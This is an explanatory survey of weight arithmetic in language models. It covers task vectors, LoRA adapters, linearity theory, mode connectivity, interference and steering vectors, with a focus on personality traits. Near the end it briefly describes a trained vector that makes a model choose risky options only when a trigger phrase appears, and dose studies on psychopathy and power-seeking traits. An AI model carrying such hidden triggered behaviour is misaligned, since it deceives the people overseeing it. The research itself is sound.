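# Comparing language models by their weights, and moving behaviour between them by adding and subtracting weight differences

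## What a weight difference is and how it is added or subtracted

Weight arithmetic changes a language model's behaviour by adding stored numbers to its weights, or subtracting them, without further training. A language model is a neural network, a long chain of calculations that turns a text into a prediction of the next word or word fragment. Its weights are the adjustable numbers in those calculations, and most of them sit in rectangular tables called matrices. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta used in many of the experiments, has about eight billion weights.

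Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm starts from random numbers and adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous body of text, so that the predictions improve. The outcome is a pretrained model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning repeats this kind of adjustment on a much smaller set of examples, such as helpful answers to questions or dialogues in an outgoing tone. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the values of the weights but neither their number nor their arrangement, so anyone who holds both models can subtract one from the other, entry by entry:

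ΔW = W_fine-tuned − W_base

A weight difference is a fine-tuned model's weights minus those of its base model, the model that fine-tuning started from. The base model may already be a chat model. Papers don't always describe the base model precisely. For example, *Personality Vector* (Sun, Baek and Kim, 2025) describes subtracting a "pre-trained model", but that model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A task vector is the same weight difference written as one long list of numbers. A chat vector is the difference between a chat model and its pretrained model, and a trait vector comes from training a model to show one personality trait, such as extraversion. It is an open question whether a trait vector isolates its trait well enough to transfer or remove that trait without changing anything else.

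### The arithmetic

To apply a weight difference, one multiplies it by a scaling coefficient α and adds it to a model of the same shape:

W_new = W + α·ΔW

If W is the base model, W + αΔW is the base model at α = 0 and the fine-tuned model at α = 1. Values in between give a mixture of the two, and α = 2 moves the weights twice as far from the base model in the same direction. A negative α subtracts the difference. The sum can include several differences, each with its own coefficient, as in W + α₁ΔW₁ + α₂ΔW₂.

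For example, let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]] and ΔW = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]], with the input (1, 1). To get each output number, we multiply the entries of one row by the matching entries of the input and add the results. The base matrix W gives (2, 1) and the weight difference ΔW gives (1, 0), so adding αΔW to W adds α times (1, 0) to the output.

| α | Resulting matrix | Output for (1, 1) | Output for (1, −1) |
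|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | [[2, 0], [0, 1]] | (2, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 1 (added) | [[2.5, 0.5], [0, 1]] | (3, 1) | (2, −1) |
| −1 (subtracted) | [[1.5, −0.5], [0, 1]] | (1, 1) | (2, −1) |
| 2 (double strength) | [[3, 1], [0, 1]] | (4, 1) | (2, −1) |

In the last column, the input is (1, −1) and the two halves of ΔW cancel, so the output is the same for every α. The effect of a weight difference therefore depends on the input, which is why one could hope for a change that affects conversation but not arithmetic.

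For a single matrix, doubling α exactly doubles the change in its output. A real network has many matrices with non-linear steps between them, so doubling α may not double the friendliness of the answers. Theory is needed to explain when the effect is still proportional to α.

Subtraction also has a second use. Suppose one copy of a model trains on talkative dialogues and another copy on reserved ones. Both copies pick up things that have nothing to do with extraversion, such as the typical length and informal register of the dataset. Write C for this shared part, and T₊ and T₋ for what is particular to each copy. Then

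ΔW₊ − ΔW₋ = (C + T₊) − (C + T₋) = T₊ − T₋

This is the paired difference. The base weights cancel as well, so subtracting one fine-tuned model directly from the other gives the same result. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds style vectors this way from models with contrasting styles, then adds them to a base model at a chosen strength. The shared part cancels only to the extent that both training runs learned it identically. If the two poles are exact opposites, the paired difference is 2T₊, so α = 0.5 adds as much of the trait as α = 1 does with the one-sided difference.

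### LoRA adapters

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of every matrix. A cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves the original matrix W untouched and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the weight difference:

ΔW = (α_LoRA / r) · BA

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is small and limits the rank of ΔW, the number of independent directions in it. Training begins with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so ΔW starts at zero. The toy difference above has this form with r = 1, because it is the column (1, 0) times the row (0.5, 0.5).

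A low-rank adapter has far fewer entries than the matrix it changes. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses rank 8. A square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 entries, while its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 256 times fewer. Personality studies often use higher ranks. *Persona Cartography* (2026) reports on adapters that amplify or suppress single traits, mostly at rank 64. At that rank, an adapter for the same matrix would have 524,288 entries.

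Most papers write α_LoRA as plain α, which makes it easy to confuse with the scaling coefficient. The researcher fixes α_LoRA before training, whereas the scaling coefficient multiplies the finished ΔW after training. Hu and colleagues note that, with the common optimiser Adam, tuning α_LoRA is roughly the same as tuning the learning rate (the size of each training adjustment), so they set it once and did not tune it.

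The two-matrix form also makes it easy to subtract or combine adapters incorrectly. To subtract an adapter, one flips the sign of either A or B, but not both, because two sign changes cancel in the product. To combine two adapters, one adds their products, B₁A₁ + B₂A₂. Adding the Bs and the As separately before multiplying also produces the cross terms B₁A₂ and B₂A₁, which are in neither adapter.

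### Size, similarity and direction

The usual measure of a weight difference's size is its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For the toy difference, this is √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71.

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two weight differences and ignores their sizes. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two norms. It is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones. The toy difference has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with [[0.5, 0], [0, 0]]. Its cosine similarity with [[0.5, −0.5], [0, 0]] is 0, even though both act on the same output number. Two random vectors with millions of entries almost always have a cosine similarity very close to 0, so a value as small as 0.1 can be far above chance.

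Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of pieces. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value, which is the factor by which it stretches the part of the input along its input direction. The pieces are ordered from largest singular value to smallest. The toy difference has only one piece, with input direction (0.71, 0.71), output direction (1, 0) and singular value 0.71. The rank of a matrix is the number of pieces with a singular value above zero, and effective rank measures how many pieces account for most of the matrix's size. A matrix can have full rank even if one piece accounts for nearly all of its size. Whether this is true of real weight differences has to be measured.

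### The first task vectors

By 2022, researchers knew that averaging the weights of related networks could produce a working network. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) instead added and subtracted weight differences, and coined the term "task vector" for such a difference.

In their best-known experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model from OpenAI, on online comments with high toxicity scores, then subtracted the resulting task vector from the original model. To test the result, they generated 1,000 texts from a provocative opening ("I don't care if this is controversial") and counted the toxic ones with an automatic classifier. To check general ability, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia articles. This score reflects how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

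| Version of GPT-2 Large | Toxic texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic comments | 57% | 16.6 |
| Toxic task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector of the same size added | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 |
| Trained to make toxic comments less likely | 0% | over 10¹⁰ |

The random vector is the most important comparison here because it rules out the possibility that any weight change of this size would have the same effect. Subtraction also beat the obvious alternative, fine-tuning on clean comments, in both columns. The model in the last row no longer produces language at all.

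The rise in perplexity to 16.9 was small by design. Ilharco and colleagues tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 and reported the largest one that kept perplexity within 0.5 points of the original. Their finding is how far toxicity fell within that limit, which varied by model. It fell from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium, but only from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small, where a random vector gave 3.2%. Wikipedia perplexity is also a narrow check, because a model could pass it and still have lost something that matters in conversation.

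The result was cleaner in image models. The team worked with CLIP, a network that matches pictures to descriptions, and eight recognition tasks such as traffic signs and handwritten digits. Subtracting a task's vector from the largest model cut its accuracy on that task from 64.8% to 19.0%, averaged over the eight tasks. Accuracy on ImageNet, a general set of photographs used as the control, fell from 75.5% to 72.9%. Using a random vector instead lowered ImageNet accuracy just as much but lowered accuracy on the target task only to 60.9%.

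Adding task vectors also worked. A single model with two vectors added kept on average 98.9% of the accuracy of two specialised models. Accuracy fell as more vectors were added. With all eight, the best model kept 91.2%, while a model trained jointly on all eight tasks reached 99.4%. For language, the team downloaded six versions of the text model T5 that other people had fine-tuned for tasks like summarising news, and pairs of these kept 96.7%.

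They also tried analogies of the form "A is to B as C is to D", where τ stands for a task vector and the vector for D is τ_C + (τ_B − τ_A). In one test they combined the vectors for "king", "man" and "woman" to teach a CLIP model the category "queen". The model's accuracy on pictures of queens rose from 0 to 42% without any training pictures of queens. The term in brackets is a paired difference, which subtracts one fine-tuned model's weights from another's so that what they share cancels out.

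Ilharco and colleagues speculate that the additions interfered so little because the vectors for different tasks were close to orthogonal (cosine similarity near 0). Similarity was higher between related tasks, such as three that all involve reading digits. If they are right, adding personality vectors may cause more interference, since five traits learned from similar dialogues are much more alike than satellite photographs and handwritten digits.

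Two of their caveats apply here. All their experiments combined models descended from the same pretrained model. Subtraction also worked worst where fine-tuning had taught the model little, because the vector then has no clear direction. A behaviour that a model already shows strongly is therefore hard to subtract, even though it is often the one someone most wants to remove.

### Weights, activations and outputs

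A weight difference exists before the model processes any text. An activation is the vector of numbers inside the network while it processes a particular text, and an output is the text it then produces. Much research on model personality works with activations. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) obtains trait vectors by prompting a model to show a trait and then to suppress it, averaging the activations over each set of responses, and subtracting one average from the other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies directions in activation space to 53 traits. Such a vector has a few thousand entries and changes the intermediate results of a calculation, whereas a weight difference can have billions of entries and changes the calculation itself. The two are not interchangeable even in principle. Many parts of a network compute x + F(x), the input plus a correction,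 and *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) shows that fine-tuning alters only F, while steering the activations after the addition alters the whole sum. The same weight difference can also affect activations quite differently depending on the text. When Sun and colleagues compared a base model with its personality-trained versions, the activations diverged progressively across layers on personality questions but showed no significant difference on school mathematics problems.

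### What "persona" and "trait" mean, and how researchers measure them

In this literature, a trait is a tendency in a model's writing that holds across many prompts. *Persona Cartography* treats a persona as a position in a space of such traits. Neither term implies anything about inner experience. Most studies borrow the Big Five traits from human psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In practice, the training data determine what a trait means. Sun and colleagues used 10,000 dialogues for the high end of each trait and 10,000 for the low end, so "high extraversion" in their study means what the 10,000 dialogues with that label have in common.

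The oldest way to measure a trait is a questionnaire. The Big Five Inventory has 44 items about traits such as being talkative, tidy or easily upset, and a model can rate its agreement with each from 1 to 5. Sun and colleagues instead had the model answer each item in its own words, as in an interview, and used GPT-4o to score the answers. On 400 answers, those scores had a correlation of 0.92 with the ratings of ten people, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. This is good evidence that GPT-4o scores the answers as people do, but the scores are still based on the model's own descriptions of itself.

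Another method gives the model ordinary requests and has a second model, the judge, rate how strongly each reply shows the trait. *Persona Cartography* uses both methods and keeps their results separate. It measures "self-identification" with a multiple-choice questionnaire and uses judge models to rate the traits in generated text.

Finally, software can measure traits by counting words. Sun and colleagues asked each model for a 300-word self-introduction and averaged the frequencies of word types that earlier research had linked to each trait. This method needs no judges, but it is crude. Their published formula gives every word type a positive sign, including negative emotion words for agreeableness.

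These measures can give very different results. When Sun and colleagues used prompts to set all five traits at once, the intended levels correlated 0.83 on average with the interview scores but only 0.29 with the word counts.

### Why questionnaire scores and behaviour come apart

Language models tend to agree with the statements they are given. *Personality in weight space*, a researcher's working site on trait adapters for the small model Qwen3.5-4B, reports that before any adapter was added, the model's average agreement was 4.64 out of 5 on items where "yes" means more of a trait. On reverse-keyed items, where "yes" means less of it, the average was 2.88, far higher than a consistent respondent would give. An adapter that changes only this tendency to agree will still change the personality scores.

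The gap goes beyond answering habits, though. In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 chat models questionnaires and then tasks from psychology, such as a card game about risk. Only about 24% of the links between traits and tasks were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Prompting for an agreeable persona sharply raised self-reported agreeableness but had almost no effect on sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed.

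The Big Five may have been the wrong thing to ask about. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) point out that these traits also predict specific acts weakly in people, with correlations rarely above 0.20. When they replaced the broad items with questions about the exact behaviour in the coming task, the correlation within one conversation reached 0.40 on three tasks where the Big Five showed none. But within one conversation, the earlier answers are still in the text the model is processing. In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared for sycophancy and survived mainly for implicit bias, which training seems to establish more firmly.

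Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, replaced human traits with 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers. Self-reports still correlated only 0.09 with human ratings of the same models' replies, while human raters and judge models agreed at 0.51. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) found much the same using scenarios built from the questionnaire statements. Contreras suggests the gap arises because chat training shapes how models describe themselves without tying the description to what they do.

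That explanation matters for weight differences because fine-tuning data can also teach a model how to describe itself. The training behind *Persona Cartography* includes self-reflection texts and is meant to change both the model's behaviour and how it identifies itself, so a shift in questionnaire scores is partly a direct result of the training. Ratings of ordinary replies are better evidence that a trait has changed.

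Judge models have biases. In Contreras's data, their ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so an adapter that only lengthens replies could appear to change the model's character. The usual safeguard is to train a control adapter the same way but without the target trait, which shows how much of a change comes from the training procedure.

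## Why weight arithmetic can work, and when theory says it should fail

Weight arithmetic works when the changes to a network's weights are small, because the output then changes roughly in proportion to them. Adding half a weight difference, for example, gives roughly half the behaviour. With larger changes the output stops being proportional, so half the difference may not give half the behaviour.

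### Small changes add up

Write θ for all the weights of the base model as one long list, τ for a task vector, and f(x; θ) for the output on an input x, such as the score of one possible next word. Each weight has a slope, the rate at which the output changes if that weight alone changes slightly. The list of all the slopes is the gradient, g(x). If the weights move a small distance ατ, each weight contributes its own movement times its slope, and the sum of these contributions is α times the product τ·g(x):

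f(x; θ + ατ) ≈ f(x; θ) + α τ·g(x)

This is the first-order Taylor expansion around the base weights. For a given input, τ·g(x) is a fixed number, so doubling α doubles the change in the output and a negative α reverses it. Two task vectors simply add their effects:

f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) ≈ f(x; θ) + α₁ τ₁·g(x) + α₂ τ₂·g(x)

Researchers call the range in which this holds the linear regime. Short fine-tuning runs are especially closely connected to it. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that they produce task vectors that are roughly the negative gradient of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces.

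### What curvature does

The slopes themselves change as the weights move. The second-order term accounts for this:

f(x; θ + ατ) ≈ f(x; θ) + α τ·g(x) + ½α² τᵀH(x)τ

H(x), the Hessian, is a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight changes. Since α² is positive for either sign of α, the new term changes the output in the same direction whether one adds or subtracts τ, and it quadruples when α doubles. With two task vectors there is also a term α₁α₂ τ₁ᵀH(x)τ₂, which is zero if either vector is absent.

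The smallest two-layer network shows all of this. Let y = w₂·w₁·x, with w₁ = w₂ = x = 1, so y = 1. Suppose fine-tuning adds 0.5 to each weight.

| α | Each weight | Output y | Actual change | Change predicted from the slopes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.05 | 1.1025 | +0.1025 | +0.1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 | +1.25 | +1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | +3 | +2 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | −1 |
| −2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
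| −4 | −1 | 1 | 0 | −4 |

Both slopes are 1, so the first-order term at α = 1 is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The second-order term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 at both α = 1 and α = −1. Adding the difference therefore raises the output by 1.25, while subtracting it lowers the output by only 0.75. When α is a tenth as large, the first-order prediction is almost exact. At α = −4 both weights are negative, so their signs cancel and the output returns to 1. Subtracting more of a difference therefore doesn't always remove more of its effect.

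We can also treat the two changes as separate task vectors, (0.5, 0) and (0, 0.5). Each alone gives 1.5. If their effects added, both together would give 2, but they give 2.25 because the second layer multiplies the first layer's output. The vectors interact even though their cosine similarity is 0, so a low cosine similarity between two weight differences does not rule out interaction between them.

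A language model has dozens of layers, and multiplying more weights together introduces higher powers of α. With a third weight in the chain, adding 0.5 to all three raises the output by 2.375, rather than the 1.5 predicted from the slopes.

### Does fine-tuning stay in the linear regime?

Fine-tuning can stay close to linear if training keeps the weights near where they began. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights. With the penalty, the paper's upper limit on the distance travelled levels off instead of growing in proportion to training time, and the paper can also bound the gap between the real model's outputs and those of its linear approximation. However, a strong penalty may keep the weights too close to their starting point for the model to learn the task.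 The paper also cites earlier experiments in which language models left the linear regime during ordinary fine-tuning, so we can't assume that an adapter trained without such a penalty stayed inside it.

*Leveraging Submodule Linearity Enhances Task Arithmetic Performance in LLMs* (2025) compares complete Llama-2 models with their layers, attention blocks and other components, using two model sizes and three fine-tuning tasks. Every type of component was far closer to linear than the complete model. Similarly, in the two-weight network, y is exactly linear in w₁ if w₂ stays fixed, and the curvature comes from changing both.

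### Linear mode connectivity and the shared starting point

The Taylor expansion describes the neighbourhood of one model. A different line of research asks what lies on the straight line between two models, θ_A and θ_B:

(1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, with t from 0 to 1

The models have linear mode connectivity if the loss along this line stays about as low as at its ends. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines the barrier between two models as the loss's largest deviation from linear interpolation between the losses at the two ends, so connected models have a barrier near zero. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) credits Frankle and colleagues with the first study of the property, in 2020. The property matters for weight arithmetic because adding a weight difference with α between 0 and 1 moves the model along such a line, from the base model toward the fine-tuned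 one.

The two-weight network shows why a shared starting point helps. The weights (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both compute y = x, but their average, (0, 0), outputs zero for every input. Two training runs from different random starts can easily end in such incompatible versions of the same solution, whereas two short runs from (1, 1) both stay near it. Real networks have many more equivalent versions, for instance ones with their hidden units in a different order.

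*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes linear connections as common when models share an early part of their training, or when someone has first aligned their equivalent versions. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) gives an idea of how much the models must share. When only the attention layers restarted from random values, the models reliably connected. When the whole model restarted, they connected on small datasets but not on large ones such as ImageNet or WikiText-103, even after a wide search over orderings of the attention heads. With more elaborate alignment, *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports meaningful interpolation between independently trained models of up to about a billion weights.

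Related chat models can connect without any alignment. Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, blended two versions of Qwen3-4B, one that answers directly ("Instruct") and one that reasons at length first ("Thinking"). Average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems was 78.4% for the Instruct model, 81.0%, 85.3% and 89.9% at blends of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and 88.2% for the Thinking model. Results changed less smoothly for a second pair, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a reasoning model from DeepSeek. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems went from 20.0% to 23.3%, back to 20.0%, and then to 36.7% and 43.3%, while the average answer jumped from 3,459 to 15,330 tokens (word fragments) between blends of 0.3 and 0.5.

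Yang and colleagues infer linear mode connectivity from the cosine similarity of the two Qwen3 models' weights, which is above 0.99 in every layer. This is weak evidence, because any two models that start from the same weights and change only a little will have a high cosine similarity. The accuracies along the path are much better evidence. But a connected path only means that the blends work well, and they could still change several behaviours at once.

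### Weight disentanglement

A shared starting point is not enough either. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard, 2023) repeated the eight-task addition experiment of Ilharco and colleagues with image models that started from random weights instead of pretrained ones. The smallest model reached an average accuracy of 48.5% when fine-tuned on single tasks, but only 5.5% with the eight task vectors added together, about the same as the 5.3% it had before any training. Something about pretraining must therefore make the vectors compatible.

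Their name for it is weight disentanglement. Suppose two tasks have entirely separate inputs, such as traffic signs and satellite photographs. A model is disentangled for these tasks if

- f(x; θ + α₁τ₁ + α₂τ₂) = f(x; θ + α₁τ₁) for every input x from task 1,
- the same expression equals f(x; θ + α₂τ₂) for every input from task 2, and
- it equals f(x; θ) for every other input.

In a disentangled model, each task vector changes the output only on its own task's inputs. That change can take any form, so the model need not be linear. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measure departures from this ideal by counting how often the predicted labels for each task's images change when the other task's vector is added to that task's own. In the CLIP image models they studied, this error was small near the pretrained weights and rose once both coefficients exceeded 1.

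Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested a then-popular explanation for why task vectors work, namely that fine-tuning stays in the linear regime. They replaced the network with its first-order approximation and applied the ordinary task vectors to it. If linearity explained the success, the results should have changed little. They also fine-tuned the approximation itself, so that training could adapt to it. In the subtraction columns below, the first number is accuracy on the task to be forgotten (lower is better) and the second is accuracy on ImageNet, the control.

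| Method | Eight vectors added, small model | Eight vectors added, large model | One subtracted, small model | One subtracted, large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 48.4% | 64.4% | 48.4% / 63.4% | 64.4% / 75.5% |
| Ordinary vectors, ordinary network | 71.4% | 85.1% | 24.0% / 60.7% | 18.0% / 72.5% |
| Ordinary vectors, linear approximation | 57.1% | 75.2% | 14.8% / 60.3% | 12.1% / 71.8% |
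| Linear approximation fine-tuned directly | 76.5% | 88.5% | 10.9% / 60.8% | 7.9% / 72.5% |

The linear approximation made addition much worse, by 14 points in the small model, so the non-linear part of the network was contributing to accuracy. Subtraction improved, however. The approximation was less accurate on each single task but kept the tasks further apart. Directly fine-tuning the approximation recovered most of the lost accuracy and kept the separation, which is why the last row is the best for both operations. The gain in addition was 5.1 points for the small model and 3.4 for the large one.

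Disentanglement is defined for tasks with different inputs, such as traffic signs and satellite photographs. Personality traits don't meet this condition, because an extraversion vector and an agreeableness vector are both supposed to change the reply to the same message. Disentanglement could still separate kinds of text, so that a trait vector changes conversation but not answers to arithmetic problems, but as defined it cannot separate two traits within one reply.

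### What later theory has changed

In a linear model, the effects of task vectors add up, but the vector for one task can still change the output on another. Iurada, Ciccone and Tommasi (2025), in *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-Tuning*, show that the vector for task 2 leaves task 1 unchanged only if τ₂·g(x) = 0 for every input x of task 1. Ordinary training doesn't enforce this condition, and enforcing it directly would require every other task's data. They instead train only the weights to which the output is least sensitive. These weights are largely the same across tasks. When the least sensitive 10%, chosen with one task's data, were removed, the models kept their accuracy on the other tasks as well.

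Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic*, propose that a pretrained model satisfies the condition because it uses different internal features for different tasks. They prove that, in the linear regime, tasks with no features in common don't interfere. They also prove that such a model will have perpendicular groups of columns in its weight matrices, and they find angles close to 90° in a CLIP model. This finding supports the theory only weakly, since random columns of this length would also be nearly perpendicular. Liu and colleagues treat the angles as a clue rather than a cause. Their guarantee doesn't cover tasks that share features, and talkative replies and warm replies probably share many.

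A third approach drops the requirement of separate inputs and asks only whether the combined model's loss on each task stays low. Moayedikia (2026), in *Interference Bounds and Merge-Aware Training Dynamics for Composable Fine-Tuned Models*, considers what happens when one adds both task vectors at full strength. The combined model is then exactly τ₂ away from the model fine-tuned on task 1 alone, so if that model has reached a minimum of its loss, the extra loss on task 1 is approximately

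½ τ₂ᵀH₁τ₂

where H₁ is the curvature of task 1's loss. The angle between τ₁ and τ₂ appears nowhere in this expression. What counts is how far τ₂ moves the weights in directions that task 1 is sensitive to. For larger movements a cubic term takes over. The formula is more informative than cosine similarity in principle, but it has not yet proved a better forecaster. In a small transformer experiment, Moayedikia found that it tracked the damage from merging no more closely than the plain length of the displacement did.

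### When a weight difference acts like a fixed vector

The condition τ·g(x) = 0 raises the question of how much a weight difference's effect varies between inputs at all. For a single matrix there is an exact answer. Let μ be the average of the inputs x that reach the matrix over some set of texts. Then

ΔWx = ΔWμ + ΔW(x − μ)

The term ΔWμ is the same for every input, so adding it is identical to adding a fixed vector to the activations at that point, a technique known as activation steering. The term ΔW(x − μ) varies with the input and averages to zero. The average squared size of the whole effect is therefore the squared size of the constant term plus the average squared size of the varying term, so we can calculate what share of the effect is constant.

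As a toy example, the weight difference ΔW = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]] adds (1, 0) to the output for the input (1, 1) and nothing for the input (1, −1). If the two inputs are equally common, the average input is (1, 0), so the constant part of the effect is (0.5, 0) and the variable part is plus or minus (0.5, 0). Half of the effect is therefore constant by the squared measure. A steering vector of (0.5, 0) would match the average effect but would be off by 0.5 in the first coordinate for each input.

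If the inputs hardly vary in the directions that ΔW responds to, the constant part dominates and steering is a good substitute. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found adapters that come close to this. They trained rank-64 LoRA adapters on one layer of Google's chat model Gemma 3 12B, for tasks such as always choosing the risky option. They then recorded what the adapter added at 40 positions, half in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The 40 vectors nearly all lay along one line. A rank-1 adapter would always produce this result because it can write in only one output direction, but a rank-64 adapter can write in up to 64.

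An adapter's effects can lie along one line and still vary in size, and even in sign, with the input. Wang and colleagues therefore extracted the shared direction and added it at a fixed strength. On a task that involved inferring a hidden function, the extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, though less consistently and with worse generalisation. Steering vectors they trained from scratch did at least as well as the adapters on the three tasks where the adapters generalised. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) reports a similar pattern for mathematics, where trained constant vectors came close to full fine-tuning and LoRA adapters usually closed the remaining gap. A more direct test is to delete the constant part of an existing adapter and see which behaviour survives. This ablation belongs with the methods for decoding weight differences.

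Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, extend the idea from one matrix to a whole network. They measure how fast a layer's activation changes as the scaling coefficient rises from zero, average this rate over many texts, and use the result as a steering vector:

v = average over x of ∂h(x, α)/∂α at α = 0

Here h is the layer's activation. The approximation's errors come from the curvature in α and from variation in the rate between inputs. In a test with three writing styles and three models, these vectors produced the requested style in 42.6% of cases on average, against 30.3% for the best of five conventional steering methods. Adding the weight differences themselves achieved 78.2%. This comparison exaggerates the advantage of weights, because the steering acted on one layer and the adapters on all of them. The gap between the vectors and the weight differences was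 widest for elaborate analogies (20.2% against 74.2%) and much narrower for bullet points (63.5% against 94.3%). One plausible reason is that an analogy has to suit the question, while bullet points look much the same in every answer.

A weight difference can therefore change a single layer's output strongly for some inputs and not at all for others, which a fixed vector cannot do. Later layers can partly make up for the fixed vector's limitation. Wang and colleagues trained a fixed vector that made the model choose risky options only when a trigger phrase was present. It was almost perfectly accurate on new examples like those it was trained on, but neither it nor the adapter carried over to the broader test.

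Steering has advantages over changing weights, because it can act on the signal that bypasses a block of the network and can shift an activation even where the input to a matrix is zero. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* derives that the better place to steer is after a block, since a vector added before the block's inner layers cannot reproduce a change to the block's last matrix. A steering method applied there, with an added vector that depends on the activation, came within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning while training 0.04% as many parameters. Training weights and steering together, with a constraint to stop them learning the same thing, improved on either alone by up to 3.8%.

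### Predictions

If this theory is right, a trait should strengthen roughly in proportion to α at moderate doses, and large doses should damage the model. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how dose affects two chat models, using a psychopathy questionnaire, a power-seeking test and a set of everyday concepts. They compared LoRA adapters, direct weight changes and steering vectors, each applied to a single layer. Each question had a matched pair of sensible answers, one showing the target trait and the other its opposite. With all three methods, the preference for the trait answer, measured in log-odds, rose linearly at small doses, then curved and flattened. The probability of giving either answer was highest near zero dose and fell as the dose moved away from zero in either direction.

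The Taylor expansion predicts that the curve has a straight section and that this section ends, but a quadratic term would not make the curve flatten. Xu and colleagues attribute the loss of coherence to activations leaving the region where the later layers learned to operate. Results at a single coefficient therefore reveal little about a trait vector. Researchers also need to measure subtraction separately, because its effect may not mirror that of addition.

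The theory also predicts that weight differences interfere when they affect the same computations. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, tested this in language models of 0.5 to 8 billion weights. They added two task vectors in 36 combinations of strengths and compared the model's next-word probabilities with a forecast that assumes no interaction. The forecast used the measured effect of each vector alone, so any curvature along a single vector didn't count against it. They then expressed the error as a percentage of the total change from the base model. For coding vectors in a 1.5-billion-weight model:

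| Combined with the coding vector | Interaction |
|---|---|
| Random vector of the same size | 0.1–0.5% |
| Mathematics vector | 2.5% |
| Safety vector | 8.5% |
| Second coding vector from another training run | 9.3% |

More closely related vectors interacted more, although the last row partly reflects dose, since two coding vectors push twice as far in much the same direction. Before training vectors for two new tasks, Zhu and colleagues predicted which pairs would interact more, and they were right in all eight of their main comparisons. Cosine similarity and other simple summaries of the weights failed to predict how the new pairs would interact.

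The result also depended on the prompt. On plain coding prompts, the interaction was 6.9 percentage points higher for code plus safety than for code plus mathematics. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the instruction template used to train the adapters, the gap shrank to 0.3 points. In a chat template not used in their training, the gap was 12.5 points. They attribute the smaller gap to the training template, which greatly amplifies each vector's separate effect and so makes the interaction a smaller share of the total. Testing two combined trait vectors only on prompts that resemble their training data could therefore miss interference that would appear in ordinary use.

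## Measurements of real weight differences: size, rank and location

Real weight differences are usually small compared with the weights they change, and they spread over many directions and nearly every layer. A few of those directions are still far stronger than would be expected by chance. These measurements matter for weight arithmetic because the linear approximation is accurate only when changes are small, and because a behaviour confined to a few directions or layers would be easier to move without moving others.

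### Size

*GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) surveyed 29 training steps in open models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. It divided the Frobenius norm of each weight difference by that of the weights before the step. This relative size depended mostly on the kind of training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

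| Training step | Size of the difference, relative to the weights |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning of the base model (11 steps) | 0.6% to 29% |
| Reinforcement or preference learning after supervised fine-tuning (12 steps) | 0.03% to 0.7% |
| Reinforcement learning directly from the base model (6 steps) | 0.1% to 0.5% in four cases, about 8% in two |

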